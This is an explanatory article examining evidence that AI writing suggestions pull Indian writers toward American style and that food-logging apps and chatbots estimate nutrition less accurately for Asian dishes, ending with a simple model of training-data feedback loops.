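The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans, so part of the change is probably a shift towards the model's own style.

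Agarwal and colleagues compared the essays each group wrote with suggestions to those the other group wrote without them. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small. The model's text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans', which could partly explain why the Indians' essays shifted more.

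The significance tests for these comparisons overstate the evidence. The main one treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they come from 118 people and each essay appears in dozens of pairs. The researchers also ran a test without this problem, training a simple classifier to guess whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of essays written with suggestions. For the emails alone, which don't mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

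The evidence that suggestions change people's choice of food is much weaker. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with suggestions chose sushi, and none of the 24 who wrote without suggestions did. If three of these 60 people would have chosen sushi anyway, there is a 21% chance that all three would be in the group with suggestions.

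Agarwal and colleagues also compared how people described the same dish. One person, writing unaided, described a Malabar-style biryani, a spiced rice dish made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with a model's suggestions, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice. The researchers say the essays written with suggestions lacked regional detail, but this one also mentions Hyderabadi biryani. The writer typed "Hyderabadi", and the model added that it "is also delicious". Different people wrote the two essays, so the comparison can't show what either person would have written under the other condition.

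The measured harms were a modest shift in Indian participants' writing style and some extra work. Suggestions cut both groups' writing time by about a third, but Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted and edited suggestions slightly more often. People elsewhere report similar problems. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 52% of 385 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria reported cultural or linguistic mismatches, though the survey was not about food. Agarwal and colleagues fear that constant suggestions could eventually make people feel their own culture is inferior, but a single writing session can't test this.

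### Training data or interface

The experiment can't isolate the effect of training data because all the suggestions came from one model, GPT-4o. The model probably suggests pizza because people often write about pizza in English, but its later training could also have shaped that default. It had learned at least some Indian material, since in a preliminary check its suggestions became Indian once the writer's text gave an Indian context.

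The interface made the default more influential because it offered a suggestion before the writer had typed anything that indicated a country, and it didn't give the model the writer's location. Someone using autocomplete usually can't ask for Indian examples, as a chatbot user can. Agarwal and colleagues propose giving the model information about the user's background or asking for samples of the user's own writing, neither of which would change the training data.

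An experiment could separate the two causes by giving some Indian writers the same model with the added instruction "the writer lives in India". If the suggestions no longer pulled them towards American style, a better interface would be enough. If the first suggestion became biryani but the descriptions stayed generic, the model might need more or better text about Indian food. A fixed national default could also create a stereotype, since many Indians like pizza.

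### Food-logging apps in 2024

Food-logging apps have a more direct effect on health. *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging* (2024), by Li, Yin and colleagues at the University of Sydney, tested popular apps available in Australia. Dietitians wrote three-day food records for a Western diet, an Asian diet and a diet based on Australian guidelines. The team entered all three into 16 apps by hand and compared the results with those from professional nutrition software.

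On average, the apps overestimated the Western diet by 1,040 kilojoules a day (about 250 kilocalories) and underestimated the Asian diet by 1,520 kilojoules (about 360 kilocalories). They also underestimated the guideline diet, by 944 kilojoules, so underestimates are not unique to Asian food. The food was logged manually, so these errors don't measure how well AI recognises food. Many apps draw on a US government food database with few Asian foods, and they may offer only one portion size for a dish such as pad thai. These gaps are in the nutrition tables rather than in AI training data.

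Seven of the apps could recognise food from photographs. The Sydney team gave them 22 pictures containing 39 food components. MyFitnessPal identified 97% of the components, while Lose It! and FatSecret identified 46%. An app that correctly named a mixed dish got credit for all its components, so answering "bibimbap" counted as six correct answers, including one for the chilli paste. Four of the apps also estimated energy, and the table shows their errors for the mixed dishes.

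| Dish | MyFitnessPal | Foodvisor | HealthifyMe | Fastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs on toast with butter | −35% | −34% | +10% | −23% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | −13% | −30% | +25% | +26% |
| Hamburger | −45% | +1% | −29% | −18% |
| Beef and vegetable stir-fry | −39% | −47% | +66% | −12% |
| Beef pho (Vietnamese noodle soup) | +16% | +49% | +12% | +3% |
| Bibimbap | +270% | +8% | +125% | −5% |
| Pearl milk tea | −55% | Not recognised | −76% | −49% |

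The average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, was 24% for the Western dishes and 55% for the Asian ones. Without bibimbap, the Asian average falls to 39%. Three Western and four Asian dishes are too few to compare cuisines reliably. Fastic's errors were slightly smaller on the Asian dishes than on the Western ones. The apps also made mistakes with familiar food. MyFitnessPal missed the butter on the toast, and none of the four apps identified the separate parts of the hamburger.

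An app that recognises food well can still misjudge its energy content. MyFitnessPal identified the most components but overestimated the energy in the bibimbap by 2,967 kilojoules, or about 710 kilocalories. Someone who relied on that figure might eat too little for the rest of the day. HealthifyMe underestimated the milk tea by about 470 kilocalories.

People with diabetes face a greater risk because some calculate their insulin dose from the carbohydrate in a meal. In the manual test, carbohydrate supplied 46% of the energy in the Asian diet, but Lose It! put it at 29% and Fastic at 69%. The Sydney team measured these errors but did not follow any patients, so harm to blood sugar is a well-founded concern that the study did not test.

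### Newer tests with chatbots and local food

General-purpose models can now estimate nutrition from photographs too. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* reports average errors of about 36% in weight and energy for ChatGPT and Claude, and higher ones for Gemini. Gemini once mistook falafel for meatballs and overestimated the protein by 360%. ChatGPT estimated the weight of a 480-gram lentil curry at 255 grams. But Claude made an even larger error when it mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and overestimated the carbohydrate by 1,788%. Examples of errors on foreign dishes can therefore mislead unless the same test includes familiar dishes.

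The most relevant recent test of Asian food is a Singapore study, *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (Lian, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers photographed and weighed 150 items from places such as food courts, homes and supermarkets in mid-2025. NutriDish, a local app whose database includes Singaporean food, had an average carbohydrate error of 5.9 grams, compared with 8.7 grams for ChatGPT-5. NutriDish's estimates were within 10 grams of a dietitian's figure for 81% of the items, and ChatGPT-5's were for 69%.

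Errors of up to 10 grams in a carbohydrate estimate generally have little effect on blood sugar, but errors of about 20 grams can affect it significantly. Someone who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate would inject two units too many if they overestimated by 20 grams, which could make their blood sugar dangerously low.

Local data may have helped NutriDish, but the app also had other advantages. It can combine two camera angles and uses an object of known size to judge portions, whereas ChatGPT-5 got a photograph and a one-line request. NutriDish was also very accurate on 44 packaged products, with a median error of 0.1 grams. Lian and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise common products, since the nutrition figures on the labels were not visible. On the other 106 items, its average error works out at about 7.2 grams, but there is no matching figure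 for ChatGPT-5.

The test probably understates how hard it is to assess meals eaten out in Singapore. Lian and colleagues excluded soup-based meals, drinks and dishes mixed with sauces because their portions are hard to judge by eye. They also dropped 12 items, including some cakes and buns, because nutrition databases had no figures for them. NutriDish was within 10 grams 91% of the time for simple foods, but only 65% of the time for meals with several components. The test also included no matching set of Western meals, so it can't show whether ChatGPT-5 does worse on Singaporean food.

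*January Food Benchmark (JFB)* (Hosseinian, Dehghani Zahedani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 photographs from users of a health app. American food was the largest named group, at 32%, and another 30% fell under "other". The main results give each model one score for all cuisines together, so a model could do well overall while failing on the less common ones. January AI, the company that made the benchmark, also built the model that scored highest.

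The 2026 review *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment* cites errors of only 4% to 5% in estimating the weight of rice and chicken under controlled conditions, but says that tools often need local training or manual corrections for mixed or culturally specific dishes. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Dietary Assessment Software*, a review by Khan, Turki and colleagues (2026), also finds the tools less consistent on such dishes, and notes that few studies have directly compared accuracy across cultures. Apps plausibly work worse for people who eat non-Western food, especially mixed dishes, but the evidence still comes from small tests.

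### When model output becomes training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn that biased suggestions could create a feedback loop, in which people accept the suggestions and publish the text, developers train new models on it, and those models make even more biased suggestions. The experiment measured only the beginning of this process, because the researchers did not train a new model on the participants' essays.

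A simple calculation shows what the loop's strength depends on. Let h be the share of people's own food writing that mentions lesser-known dishes, and s the corresponding share in a model's training text. Suppose the model mentions these dishes at only a fraction k of the rate in its training text, and models write a fraction a of the next training set. The new share is then

s_new = (1 − a)h + a·k·s.

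If a, h and k stay the same, repeated rounds of training bring s to

s_final = h(1 − a) / (1 − a·k).

With k = 0.5, the final share is 82% of h if models write 30% of the text, but only 18% if they write 90%. The share therefore levels off as long as people keep writing about these dishes. It would fall further if suggestions also changed what people write, because h would fall too. None of these studies estimates a or k for food writing on the web. Developers could weaken the loop by removing model-written text or giving human writing more weight.

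Some experimental evidence supports one step. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced people's captions with machine-written ones, the models they trained became less accurate. But they replaced every caption, whereas the web mixes human and machine writing.

Food-logging apps could also feed a model's mistakes back into training data. GPT-4o labelled the photographs in the January benchmark, users could accept or correct the labels, and a human reviewer then checked them all. A developer who skipped that review and trained on accepted labels would be relying on users to notice mistakes. Users would probably correct "meatballs" to "falafel", but few people can tell by looking at a plate of bibimbap that the calorie count is wrong.
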